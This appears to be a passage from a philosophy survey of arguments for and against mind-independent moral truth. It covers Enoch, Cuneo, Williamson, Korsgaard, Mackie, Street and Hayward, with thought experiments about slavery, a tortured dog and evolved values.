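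Enoch admits that these tests show only that moral claims are meant to be objective. Many Catholics would say that their church's doctrines would be true even if they had grown up without believing them, but this doesn't make Catholicism true. An error theorist could accept both premises and say that we are all committed to a mistake. Enoch still thinks the tests matter, because anyone who believes that some things are wrong is already committed to objectivity and needs a strong reason to give it up.

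Others can question the first premise. In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder distinguish aiming to make people as happy as possible from aiming to do so *as long as you care about their happiness*. The child wants to avoid spinach as long as he dislikes it, whereas opponents of slavery want it to end whether or not they go on opposing it. They could therefore be glad that they don't accept slavery even if its wrongness came from their own attitudes.

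A realist can reply that the man who is glad to have missed the eighteenth century thinks he would have been *mistaken* about slavery, not merely that he would have had attitudes he now dislikes. An appraiser relativist, who judges by the speaker's standards, can agree that he would have been mistaken by his present standards. But she must add that his eighteenth-century self could have said, with equal truth, that he is mistaken today, which most opponents of slavery would deny.

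The test counts against actual endorsement, but defenders of ideal endorsement pass it easily. Scanlon can say that the man is right to be glad, since he would otherwise have accepted a practice that its victims could reasonably reject. To test Scanlon's view, we would need a different remark, such as "I'm glad that impartial people would condemn slavery, because if they approved of it, it would be allowed, and it's wrong!" It is hard to say whether this is a joke, because although we can easily imagine liking spinach, we cannot easily imagine a person who weighs everyone's objections fairly and still approves of slavery.

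### Tossing a coin over the dog

Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either to insist. But suppose they have to defuse a bomb, and one knows they must cut the red wire while the other wrongly thinks it is the blue one. The one who knows should insist on the red wire.

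In an example from Sepielli's review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), two people find a stray dog. One wants to care for it while they look for its owner, and the other wants to torture it. Enoch's argument from impartiality applies to cases like this:

1. When people's plans conflict only because they prefer different things, they should find an impartial solution, such as tossing a coin, and neither should insist on getting her way.
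2. If morality came from preferences, the conflict over the dog would be of this kind.
3. So they should toss a coin to decide whether to torture the dog.
4. But they shouldn't.
5. So morality doesn't come from preferences.

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Manne and Sobel attack the first premise with counterexamples. If you have two watches and I want them both, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't mix dog food with the sprouts. Enoch accepts that the premise has exceptions, and has suggested that it applies when people have to act together, or that there is always some pressure to compromise but other considerations often outweigh it. Manne and Sobel reply that if the premise covers only joint action, the need to cooperate may explain the compromise, and that if it covers every conflict, it has absurd results. For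 example, I might wish there were more stars in the sky while you like it as it is, but I am under no pressure to become indifferent between the two.

They think people may insist on getting their way when it is *important* that they do, whether or not the disagreement is moral. They test this by changing Enoch's examples. Suppose the two friends plan to spend the afternoon volunteering. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, the other to help teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Their disagreement is moral but minor, so they should still compromise. Now suppose the man who wants to torture the dog agrees that it is wrong, and wants to do it for that very reason. He and the person who objects no longer disagree about morality, but they still should not settle the matter by tossing a coin.

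Enoch gives a counterexample in which the only two doctors in a town are both grieving and would each prefer not to work. They should share the shifts, although staying at home matters a great deal to each of them. Manne and Sobel answer that it matters even more that somebody treats the patients. If the two were hospital clowns, perhaps both could stay at home.

The realist can best reply by asking what makes the dog's pain important, since it isn't important to the torturer. Manne and Sobel mean to include importance that isn't *to* anyone in particular. They concede that a crude subjectivist, who thinks moral truths are about the speaker's own preferences, may not be entitled to appeal to it, and they leave open whether more sophisticated theories are. So their objection seems to weaken Enoch's argument without showing that the crudest view it targets is defensible.

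Sepielli suggests that the dog is also a party to the conflict, so an impartial solution has to count its interests, which easily outweigh the torturer's. Enoch rejected a similar proposal by the philosopher Stephen Finlay because it treats the torturer's view as a reason that is outweighed, rather than as no reason at all. Sepielli answers that impartiality between people does not require counting all their preferences, and that cruel ones may count for nothing.

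Björnsson and Francén Olinder think that people need moral attitudes to settle clashes between ordinary preferences, so a person who judges that torturing the dog is wrong has already taken everyone's preferences into account. It would make no sense to weigh that judgment again as one more preference. This explains why the friends should compromise about tennis but not about the dog, and it doesn't require any moral facts.

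A subjectivist can also deny that impartiality requires compromise. On this view, a person acts impartially if she wants others to do well regardless of who they are. The woman who protects the dog wants to prevent its pain, and would want the same if someone else had found it. The tennis player who insists on tennis puts her own enjoyment first. Enoch could reply that, if subjectivism is true, a concern for everyone's welfare is just another preference, and the woman who protects the dog imposes it on someone who doesn't share it. But she acts because the dog would suffer, not because she has this preference. That seems a good answer, unless acting impartially also requires her to believe that suffering matters regardless of what anyone prefers.

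Cultural relativists can avoid part of the problem. If a society's rules determine what is wrong, two members who disagree about the dog disagree about what those rules require, and one of them is mistaken, as in the bomb case. Relativists have more trouble when the two sides belong to different societies. If, as Velleman says, an abolitionist and a slave owner have only a practical disagreement, Enoch's principle seems to imply that they should compromise, perhaps by freeing half the slaves.

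Enoch intends the argument to cover every theory that makes moral truth depend on our responses, but Scanlon's theory seems safe. If two people disagree about which principles nobody could reasonably reject, the one who is right may insist, just as she may insist on cutting the red wire. The argument is a greater threat to theories that start from each person's own values. Street's Caligula makes no mistakes, so only a difference in values divides him from the people trying to rescue his prisoner. Street could reply that the rescuers have no reason to compromise with a torturer unless their own values give them one. To extend the argument to Scanlon, Enoch would need his separate objection, from *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that philosophers who base morality on responses cannot justify privileging some responses over others.

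### What deliberation cannot do without

The arguments so far concern what moral claims commit us to. Enoch also wants to show that some of those commitments are true. Harman had challenged realists to explain why anyone should believe in moral facts. Scientists believe in electrons because electrons help to explain what they observe, but moral facts did not seem to be needed for explaining any observation. Enoch replies that explaining things is not the only activity we cannot do without. His article *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) draws an analogy with mathematics, where some philosophers believe in numbers because science cannot do without them. The argument has four steps:

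1. If we cannot rationally give up a project, and the project cannot do without a certain kind of thing, we are justified in believing that such things exist.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation cannot do without normative truths, meaning truths about what we have reason to do, which we discover and don't create.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

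The third step relies on the difference between deliberating and picking. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup just picks. Korsgaard's lawyer, deliberating about whether to destroy the will, seems to be looking for an answer she could get wrong.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder agree that someone deciding what to do is looking for something she cannot make up, but deny that it has to be a normative truth. She might ask which choice would cause the least suffering. That question has an answer whatever her attitudes are, even if she asks it only because she cares about suffering.

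Enoch answers that deliberation "loses much of its initial appeal" if we think reasons depend on our attitudes. The lawyer's case gives him some support, since she began to doubt her disapproval after Hume convinced her it was only a feeling people have because it is useful. But someone who decides to spare a dog because torture would hurt it need not lose interest in the dog when she learns that she made this decision because she cares about it.

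Even if deliberation commits us to normative truths, there might not be any. Perhaps we cannot deliberate without assuming that we have free will, but that doesn't show that we have it. Sepielli adds that people tend to become more confident of success while carrying out a plan, and less confident when they step back. The extra confidence helps them act, but it is not evidence that the plan will work.

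Enoch defends the first step by pointing out that we have to start with some basic methods of forming beliefs. We rely on memory and perception, and we infer that the best explanation of something is probably true. Any attempt to justify these methods would probably have to use them. But we don't think every basic method is acceptable, since nobody should infer that the *worst* explanation is true. Enoch thinks the acceptable methods are the ones we need for projects we cannot rationally abandon, such as explaining and deliberating.

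Sepielli would rather say that we may trust good explanations because, in our world, they tend to be true. We have no similar reason to think that the assumptions deliberation requires tend to be true. Enoch thinks this defence of explanation is circular, because we would need inference to the best explanation, or something like it, to learn that the world is like that. Sepielli suspects that Enoch's own claims about what creatures like us cannot abandon are circular in the same way. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, also argues that we can accept the argument for electrons without accepting the one for normative truths.

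In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to repair the argument by starting with inquiry instead of action. Kelley argues that we are justified in believing in normative facts because we could not inquire successfully without that belief. This brings the argument closer to the scientific case, because inquiry aims at truth. A critic could still object that a belief may help us learn about other things without being true.

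Enoch's conclusion is about reasons in general, not morality in particular. If the argument works, some truths about reasons don't depend on actual or ideal endorsement, which would refute Street's view. But Scanlon already accepts such truths and constructs right and wrong from them. To reach a mind-independent *moral* standard, Enoch has to combine this argument with the one about the dog, and the dog argument seems weakest against theories like Scanlon's.

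### Reasons for belief

People who argue against moral realism offer reasons to believe that it is false. Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), argues that they cannot consistently do this while denying that there are moral facts. The claim that it is unreasonable to believe in astrology states an *epistemic* fact, one about which beliefs are justified. Lenman's review of *The Normative Web* sets out Cuneo's main argument, which goes roughly as follows:

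1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are any moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo supports the first step by reviewing common objections to moral facts. Moral facts are supposed to give people reasons regardless of what those people want, they fit awkwardly into the scientific picture of the world, they seem to explain little, and people persistently disagree about them. Cuneo thinks that epistemic facts share all these features. Suppose my goal is always to believe the worst of you, and I see you rescue children from a fire. I have good reason to believe that you are brave, even though this belief frustrates my goal.

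The second step is hard to deny, because a person who says there are no reasons to believe anything cannot consistently say that we have reason to believe her.

Critics have concentrated on the first step. As *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* reports, Chris Heathwood thinks that we can reduce epistemic facts to purely descriptive ones but cannot do the same with moral facts. Lenman offers a reduction of this kind. One thing, A, is evidence for another, B, if it makes B more probable given what else we know, e:

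P(B | A and e) > P(B | e)

Suppose there is a fire on a certain hill on 1% of all days, but on 60% of the days when smoke is rising from it. Then smoke is evidence of fire, and this is no more mysterious than the fact that fires produce smoke. But if someone says that "wrong" just means "causes suffering", we can still sensibly ask whether causing suffering is always wrong. If Heathwood is right, a person can reject moral facts without giving up any of her evidence.

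Cuneo could answer that a fact about probability doesn't by itself settle what anyone should believe. Lenman agrees that saying evidence counts in favour of *believing* something is a further claim, but thinks an expressivist can explain this claim as an endorsement. He imagines some highly intelligent cows who come across a book about catching fish. They admire its accuracy, but it gives them no guidance because they eat grass. Some equally intelligent seals find the same book fascinating because they care about catching fish. We care about getting things right, so facts about evidence guide us as facts about fishing guide the seals.

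This makes the first step doubtful. Cuneo's example of my corrupt goal shows that evidence doesn't depend on what I want, but the formula already implies that. The example doesn't show that I would be required to follow the evidence if I had no interest in the truth. Realists can insist that I would be, though anyone who doubts that morality binds the indifferent will probably doubt this too.

Suppose the first step of Cuneo's argument is true, and moral facts are like epistemic ones. A society cannot make astrology reasonable by accepting the rule that people should plan their lives by the stars, so it cannot make slavery right by accepting it either. The argument therefore counts against the view that actual endorsement makes rules binding. A constructivist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because she believes in moral facts but thinks they depend on ideal endorsement.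 Cuneo could ask whether smoke is evidence of fire because ideal reasoners would treat it as evidence. It seems more natural to say they would treat it as evidence because it makes fire more likely. But a constructivist can agree about smoke and deny that moral facts resemble evidence in this respect, since the similarities Cuneo lists don't show what either kind of fact depends on.

### Williamson's ordinary moral facts

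Williamson thinks that philosophers go wrong by treating moral facts as special. *Good as Usual* (2025) collects and expands his work on the subject. He holds that we often state mind-independent truths about value, and that we know many of them in ordinary ways. The case can be put like this:

1. We should explain moral language and moral knowledge in the same way as other language and knowledge, unless we have a good reason not to.
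2. Our best general theories of language count moral sentences as true or false.
3. By ordinary standards, we know that some of them are true, such as "slavery is wrong".
4. What these sentences say would be true whatever attitudes we had.
5. So we know some mind-independent moral truths.

For the second step, Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, points out that words of every kind can be combined in one sentence. "Four good nurses helped" combines a number, an evaluation and a description, so a theory of meaning has to handle them all together. The theories that do this best are those that explain meaning in terms of truth.

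Williamson (2022) defends the third step in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* by arguing that we know slavery is wrong even though we would have thought otherwise if we had grown up in a society that accepted it. We would also have thought that the earth was flat if we had grown up among people who were sure of it, but we still know that it is round. He also argues that we don't need a special moral sense to have moral knowledge. A person who reads that somebody poisoned Alex can judge that the poisoning was wrong in much the same way as they can judge that it was premeditated. People recognise furniture, rudeness and cruelty without reasoning step by step, and Williamson sees no reason to treat wrongness differently.

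A critic can answer that we can check the shape of the earth in ways that don't depend on our upbringing. Williamson would say that members of a flat-earth society might also trust their experts, and that we can call those experts unreliable only because we already know the earth is round. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the mere possibility of a different upbringing rules out knowledge. It won't persuade a relativist, who agrees that we know slavery is wrong but thinks we know this because our own standards condemn it.

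The fourth step is the one that matters for realism. Street objects that a community with different attitudes might use "good" for something quite different. If so, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show that our use was the right one. Williamson replies that this confuses words with facts. If we used the numeral "2" to mean three, the sentence "*E* = *mc*²" would be false, but the laws of physics would be the same. Likewise, if people on another planet used "water" for some other clear liquid, water would still be H₂O. Our attitudes may determine what "good" refers to, but not whether things have the property it refers to.

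Williamson admits that some values may then be of only local interest. When a leopard chases an impala, a successful hunt is good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Neither is mistaken, and what nourishes a leopard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Moral thinkers may try to get beyond such local values, as physicists try to get beyond a local view of the universe. Williamson thinks it is an open question how far they can go.

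This defence does not rule out actual endorsement unless realists also show that the abolitionist and the slave owner are talking about the same property. Suppose instead that they use "wrong" for different properties because they have different attitudes. Each can then state mind-independent truths about the property they mean. The abolitionist can truly say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone accepted it, but an appraiser relativist can say that too.

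Williamson's argument also doesn't rule out ideal endorsement. He uses a theory on which two sentences state the same fact if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. On this theory, if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is the same fact as the fact that seven is prime. Williamson calls this "strange, but true", and it makes it easy to show that the fact doesn't depend on our attitudes. But the dispute with constructivists is about what *explains* the wrongness of torture. A constructivist can agree that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance and say that this is because people could always reasonably reject it. Williamson's theory doesn't distinguish between necessary facts, so he would have to reject the question of what explains this one rather than answer it in the realist's favour.

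Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that this kind of realism is true, and even "cheap", but argues that it doesn't tell us what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. There is also a different property, which Clarke-Doane calls *ought-twin*, and we ought-twin *not* to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts could still wonder which to act on. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

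A realist might say that "ought" marks a more natural division in the world than "ought-twin" does. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities call different foods "tasty", and one happens to like exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical element. Its word picks out a more natural property, but this doesn't mean its members have better taste.

A more direct reply is that once a person knows what she ought to do, all things considered, she has nothing left to wonder about. Ought-twin would then be like schmetiquette, the invented code that sets a standard of correctness but gives nobody a reason. Clarke-Doane would respond that ought-twin gives us reasons-twin, and that knowing a fact about reasons is still different from deciding to act on it. No fact settles the question if "settling" it means forming an intention.

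This last point seems right, but it requires more of moral facts than we usually do. A doctor can tell a patient which drug will cure him without deciding for him whether to take it. Clarke-Doane's challenge also applies to every theory on which moral claims state facts. A person who knows what her society accepts, or what everyone would accept under ideal conditions, can still ask whether to do it.

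## Arguments against a mind-independent standard

Clarke-Doane asks how knowing a moral fact could settle what to do. Korsgaard put a similar question to realists in the 1990s. A woman who will die unless she does something morality forbids might ask whether she really has to die. A realist can answer that it is true that she must, and repeat the grounds, for example that the act would kill an innocent person. But she already accepts that morality forbids the act, and wants to know why she has to do what morality requires.

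Korsgaard's objection runs roughly as follows:

1. According to realists, the woman is bound because it is a fact that she must refuse, and this fact does not depend on anyone's will.
2. If she doubts that she is bound, she doubts that there is any such fact.
3. So the realist cannot remove her doubt by pointing to the fact.
4. A theory of what makes moral standards binding should be able to answer her.
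5. So realism fails as a theory of this kind.

Korsgaard thinks people believe in independent moral facts because they are already confident that they have obligations. If so, the belief cannot restore that confidence once they have lost it. Thomas Nagel, defending the claim that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, admitted that he found the claim hard to argue for because it seemed self-evident to him. Korsgaard remarks that Nagel isn't worried about the claim, but his confidence doesn't help someone who doubts it.

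In 2017 Shamik Dasgupta pressed a similar objection against realists such as Parfit and Enoch, who say that goodness is neither a natural property nor reducible to one. It is easy to see why pain and our own goals matter to us, but Dasgupta asked why this further property should matter more. Calling it "goodness" doesn't answer this unless the property deserves the name. The philosopher David Lewis had made the same complaint about a theory of laws of nature, saying that nobody gets mighty biceps just by being called "Armstrong".

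Realists such as Boyd and Brink, who think that moral facts are natural facts, can answer Dasgupta's question more easily. If wrongness has to do with human suffering, we can see why people care about it. But somebody who doesn't care about suffering can still ask Foot's question, which is what reason he has to avoid causing it.

When a Londoner tells a visitor from Rome that people in London queue, she can ask why that should matter to her. She can ask the same question when a moral realist tells her that pushing in is unfair. If realists cannot answer it, a mind-independent standard explains obligation no better than a social rule does.

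### A reason to care about reasons

H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1912 that such questions rest on a mistake. If someone asks why she should do her duty, we can say "because it is your duty", which assumes what she is asking about, or "because it will make you happy", which is irrelevant. Later realists put the point in terms of reasons. If the woman facing death accepts that she has decisive reason to refuse, she cannot sensibly ask for a further reason to act on it, because she would be asking for a reason to care about reasons.

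Chappell's *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* gives a version of this reply that also deals with Dasgupta's question. We can doubt whether a property matters if we can describe it without saying that it matters. Somebody can know that an act would please God, or would increase the world's supply of helium, and still wonder whether that counts in its favour. But non-naturalists hold that goodness has no description of this kind. We can think of it directly only as goodness, so anyone who asks "I see that this is good, but is it good?" has already given the answer.

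Chappell also denies that realists want us to care about a strange property instead of pain. A list of what matters in life would include love, happiness and other people, and it would be odd to add goodness. A father who comforts his crying son only because doing so is right has missed the point. On this view, the property marks which ordinary facts matter. Frank Jackson had objected that nobody would say, "This action will kill many and save no one, but what really counts against it is an extra property." Chappell agrees that the deaths are what count against the action. The extra property is what we attribute to the deaths when we say that they count.

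This seems a good answer to the charge that realists care about the wrong things, but it does not show that anything has the property. A purely normative property would certainly matter if it existed, yet the woman facing death can reply that she doubts it exists. Korsgaard is therefore right that realism gives her nothing new to go on.

The fourth step, that a theory of what makes standards binding has to answer the visitor, is the doubtful one. An account of what makes a banknote genuine need not convince a shopkeeper who suspects that a particular note is forged. Realists can also point to a difference between their answer and the Londoner's. The visitor can consistently agree that everybody in London accepts the rule and deny that she has any reason to queue, but she would contradict herself if she agreed that she has decisive reason to queue and denied that she has any. If there are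 facts of the kind realists believe in, they bind people in a way that facts about acceptance do not.

### Offside and grue

Many people who reject irreducible moral facts think science can describe the world as it is in itself, without any values. Dasgupta (2025) argues in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* that this combination is unstable.

Whether a striker is offside depends on where the players are standing, not on what anybody thinks. But people invented the category to make football enjoyable, and they have since changed the rule, which referred to the third-last opponent in 1866 and now refers to the second-last. So a judgment can be true regardless of our opinions and still use concepts that we made for our own purposes. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems different, because we seem to have discovered the category of electrons.

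To explain the difference, Dasgupta borrows an invented colour from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Dasgupta's version, something is *grue* if it is first observed before 2050 and green, or not first observed before 2050 and blue. An imaginary people called the Gruesters classify things as grue where we classify them as green. They say many true things, but they seem to be using the wrong concepts. If green is the better concept, and not just the one that suits us, something must make it better independently of us.

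If a philosopher says that green is a "natural" property and that it is right to think in terms of natural properties, the Gruesters can reply that grue is "gratural" and that it is "gright" to think in terms of gratural properties. Dasgupta argues that only a fact about which way of thinking is *really* right could break the tie. If that fact consisted in some further, non-normative property, the Gruesters could invent a rival to that property too. So a fully objective description of the world requires a normative fact that does not reduce to anything else. The distinction between ourselves and the world, which we use to say that a truth does not depend on us, requires such a fact too.

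Dasgupta does not believe in irreducible normative facts, and concludes that no description captures the world as it is in itself, but notes that anyone committed to objectivity can draw the opposite conclusion and accept such facts. A realist could then say that ethics is not alone in needing them. This would help answer people who trust physics but distrust ethics, though a fact about which concepts to think with would not show that torture is wrong. A Gruester could also repeat Dasgupta's earlier question and ask why she should care about this fact.

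### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie thought that if moral facts did have authority over everyone, this would be a good reason to doubt that they exist. He took Plato's Form of the Good as a picture of what they would have to be like. Anyone who knew the Form would see what to pursue and would be moved to pursue it, whatever else she wanted. His argument from "queerness", meaning strangeness, goes roughly like this:

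1. An objective value would guide and motivate anyone who knew about it, regardless of what she wanted.
2. Nothing else that we know of does this.
3. We could detect such values only with a special faculty, unlike perception or ordinary reasoning.
4. We should not believe in such strange things, or in a faculty for detecting them, if we can explain people's moral beliefs without them.
5. We can.
6. So we should not believe in objective values.

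Realists can give up part of the first premise. People often know that something is wrong and want to do it anyway, so a moral fact might give someone a reason without motivating her. It is still strange that the reason does not depend on her desires. Realists can reply, as Cuneo does, that reasons for belief don't depend on desires either, though this comparison helps them less if Lenman is right that facts about evidence are just facts about probability.

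Williamson denies the third premise, since he thinks we recognise wrongness much as we recognise rudeness. Non-naturalists can't say this as easily, because nearly all of them hold that moral facts cause nothing. We see a chair partly because it reflects light into our eyes, but on their view the wrongness of a whipping has no effect on anyone. They often compare moral facts with numbers, which also cause nothing. The comparison helps somewhat, though how we know about numbers is also a puzzle.

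Mackie also asked how moral facts are connected to ordinary ones. We say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and he wondered what in the world this "because" could refer to. Chappell answers that basic moral truths have no further explanation, and that pain could not have failed to be bad. Constructivists share this drawback, since they also rely on a basic principle that they cannot trace to a source.

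The argument counts against Scanlon's truths about reasons as well as moral realism, because those truths are also supposed to hold whatever people want or believe, which makes them strange in the same way. A philosopher who can't believe in such facts has to move at least as far from realism as Street, who holds that reasons come from a person's own values.

In defence of the fifth premise, Mackie suggested that people mistake social pressure for a demand that no society made. A society needs its members to follow certain rules and presses them to do so, and they absorb this pressure and apply it to themselves and others. This is a plausible account of how people might come to believe in objective values whether or not there are any. However, it would apply to rules about queuing as well as rules about torture, and most people do not think the rule about queuing would survive if everybody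 dropped it.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Mackie's other main argument begins with the variety of moral codes. He thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than the reverse. If people's ways of life generally shape their moral opinions, those opinions do not seem to be better or worse attempts to perceive an independent truth.

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that moral disagreement alone doesn't disprove a mind-independent standard. Ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we don't, but they may have been wrong. Arguments from disagreement therefore need a further claim, and Enoch sorts them by the claim they add.

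| Added claim | Enoch's answer |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to call another culture mistaken | That may be a reason not to say so, but it is not evidence against realism |
| Moral truths would be obvious to everyone | Realists need not accept this |
| People have duties only if they have motives to fulfil them, and motives vary | The claim about duties needs its own argument, which would do all the work |
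| Communities that call different acts "wrong" may mean different things by the word | Realists owe a theory of what moral words mean, but they would owe one even if everybody agreed |
| People share no method for settling moral disputes | This is only a further disagreement |

Mackie's version adds that differences in people's ways of life explain moral disagreement better than realism can. As Enoch notes, a realist could accept this and say that there are moral truths but our opinions don't reflect them. That would save realism, but the realist would have to admit that we know nothing about right and wrong.

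Enoch's better reply is that realists can also explain much of the moral disagreement. Some of it comes only from different factual beliefs. Enoch doubts that this explains every case, since a Nazi would not start defending human rights just because he learned about the psychology of humiliation.

Enoch thinks much of the remaining moral disagreement comes from self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we do something terribly wrong unless we give most of our money to relieve famine. If they are right, self-interest would explain why almost nobody agrees, since agreeing would mean giving up nearly everything or thinking of ourselves as moral monsters. It would also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake, and why the American South defended slavery while the North condemned it, rather than the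 reverse.

That explains the dispute about slavery well, but it works less well for abortion or capital punishment, where many people on each side have nothing obvious to gain. Realists can add that such questions are difficult and that people reason badly about them, but a relativist could say that people have absorbed different standards. Enoch accepts that our judgment of which explanation is better depends partly on how plausible realism was to begin with.

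A further argument is that in some disputes both sides seem informed, careful and rational, and if neither has made a mistake, there is nothing to be mistaken about. Enoch gives the example of Joan and John, who are both sober, attentive and good at arithmetic but get different answers to the same long calculation. We conclude that at least one of them slipped, even if we cannot find the slip, because we already think that the calculation has only one answer. A realist can say the same about Dan and Dana, who disagree about whether the state should criminalise certain drugs.

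In practice, Joan and John would check each other's work and soon agree, while Dan and Dana might argue for years. Enoch grants that such disputes count somewhat against realism for someone who has not yet taken sides. He also grants that widespread agreement would have been evidence for realism, so its absence leaves realism a little worse off. These concessions are fair, and they give disagreement some weight as an objection, though not much.

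### The Darwinian dilemma

Charles Darwin wrote that if humans were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In 2006, Sharon Street used evolution's influence on our values to pose what she called a Darwinian dilemma for realists.

People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good for good. Natural selection would favour all three attitudes, since people who had them would tend to leave more descendants. Street argues:

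1. Natural selection has greatly influenced our basic evaluative attitudes, and through them our moral judgments.
2. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, then either selection pushed us towards those truths or it did not.
3. If it did not, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our judgments were mostly true.
4. If it did, this must be because grasping the truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. But that is a poor scientific explanation of why we have these attitudes.
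5. So realists must accept either that our moral judgments are probably unreliable or an explanation that is bad science.

Street thinks the explanation is poor because moral judgments did not help our ancestors in the way that seeing tigers did. An ancestor who saw tigers only when there were tigers survived more often than one who saw them at random, and we cannot explain her advantage without mentioning tigers. An ancestor who believed that she ought to feed her children also had more surviving children, but the belief would have had this effect whether or not it was true. We need to mention only that it led her to feed them, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

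A realist may say that we can use reason to correct the attitudes we inherited. Street answers that we correct some evaluative attitudes by relying on others, which selection also influenced. Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue, however, that selection is unlikely to have favoured the principle that a stranger's good matters as much as our own. If they are right, at least one important moral belief has a different origin. But most realists also want to keep the belief that parents have special duties to their children, which is among the easiest to explain by selection.

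Enoch accepts that selection did not favor moral beliefs for being true, but denies that the match between our beliefs and the moral truth has to be a coincidence. Selection made us value survival and things that promote it, because creatures that valued them survived. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection made us value something good, and our attitudes started out roughly correct. Others give the same kind of explanation using pleasure instead of survival, and Copp gives one using the meeting of a society's needs.

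Street objects that this reply assumes what is at issue. If you learn that somebody set your watch by rolling dice, you cannot use the watch's reading to show that the dice happened to give the correct time. Similarly, she thinks, a realist who learns where his belief in the value of survival came from cannot use that belief to show that its origin was a good one. Darwin's imaginary women could give the same defence by saying that killing one's brothers is good and that selection luckily led them to value it.

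Enoch's side can reply that no basic way of forming beliefs could pass a test this strict, since biologists rely on their own eyesight when they explain why our eyes are mostly reliable. Street can answer that the study of eyes might have shown that they are unreliable. Biologists do discover illusions, and their theory explains how light from an object affects what we see. Enoch's explanation, by contrast, would support any set of values that selection happened to produce.

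This last point seems right. Enoch shows that if survival is good, evolution need not have made our moral beliefs unreliable, so realism is consistent with what we know about our origins. But he does not give a person who has begun to doubt her values much reason to trust them again. In *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, Werner reports that philosophers still disagree about whether and how realists can meet challenges of this kind.

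Street recommends giving up the independence of moral truth. If reasons come from what we value, we should expect our values to be a fair guide to our reasons. But on this view, women who had evolved like bees, and whose values were coherent, would have had good reason to kill their brothers. The dilemma also does not support the view that whatever a society accepts is right, since a society's rules may conflict with the values of the people who have to live under them.

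### Hayward's partner

The earlier objections are that realism is unhelpful, strange or hard to reconcile with science. Hayward (2019) argues in *Immoral realism* that it is morally wrong to believe non-naturalist realism.

We judge people partly by the conditions they place on their commitments. Two men may be equally devoted to their partners. If one would stop caring on discovering that his partner had been cheating on him for five years, many people would understand. If the other would stop caring if she put on weight, he is, in Hayward's words, a "nasty brute", even if she never does. Hayward thinks non-naturalists also accept an indecent condition:

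1. They hold that things matter only if there are non-natural moral facts. Parfit said that if there were no such truths, nothing would matter.
2. These facts cause nothing, so without them my partner's pain, our history and my promises to her would all be just the same.
3. So non-naturalists must accept that, even with all this unchanged, I might have no obligation to comfort her when she is in pain.
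4. It would betray her to make my commitment depend on such a condition.
5. So accepting non-naturalism involves accepting something immoral.

Hayward compares Parfit with a baseball fan who says that nothing matters if the New York Mets lose tonight, and with Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks everything is permitted if there is no God. Even if God is dead, people still have needs and pains. Hayward allows that some discoveries ought to change everything. If my partner were a figment of my imagination, I would owe her nothing. But the absence of non-natural facts would make no difference to her. Error theorists conclude that nothing matters, and realists avoid that conclusion only because they believe non-natural facts exist.

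Bedke (2014), in *A Menagerie of Duties?*, claims that people do not tend to give up their moral judgments when they accept that there are no non-natural properties. If so, most people do not make their moral commitments conditional on such properties existing.

A realist may reply to Hayward that if wrongness is a non-natural property, asking whether an act has that property is just asking whether it is wrong. It is hardly indecent to say that I have no obligation to comfort my partner if it isn't true that I ought to. But this sounds innocent only because it doesn't mention the non-natural property. The realist must also accept that I have no obligation to comfort my partner if failing to do so lacks that property, and this is the version Hayward objects to.

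Chappell suggests a better answer. If a trustworthy oracle announced that pain has no non-natural properties, a non-naturalist could give up non-naturalism and still believe that pain is bad. Similarly, if people who think that consciousness is non-physical learned that everything is physical, they would decide that they had been wrong about what consciousness is, not that they were unconscious. A realist can therefore be confident of her theory without being prepared to abandon her partner if the theory turns out to be false.

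With this reply, the realist avoids Hayward's charge, but she has to give up Parfit's claim that nothing would matter if her theory were false. She would also be placing more trust in her belief that pain matters than in her theory of why it does. Korsgaard could say this was her own point, since the realist's confidence in morality never came from the theory. A realist can agree and still think the theory is true.

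Hayward suggests that the objection may extend to other demanding theories of what morality requires to be real. It also seems to apply to the view that obligations come only from what a society accepts. A conventionalist of that kind has to say that if people around us stopped accepting that partners should comfort each other, I would owe my partner no comfort, even though her pain would be just as bad. Scanlon's condition is less offensive because it depends on what my partner could reasonably object to, and her pain is the sort of thing that gives her an objection.
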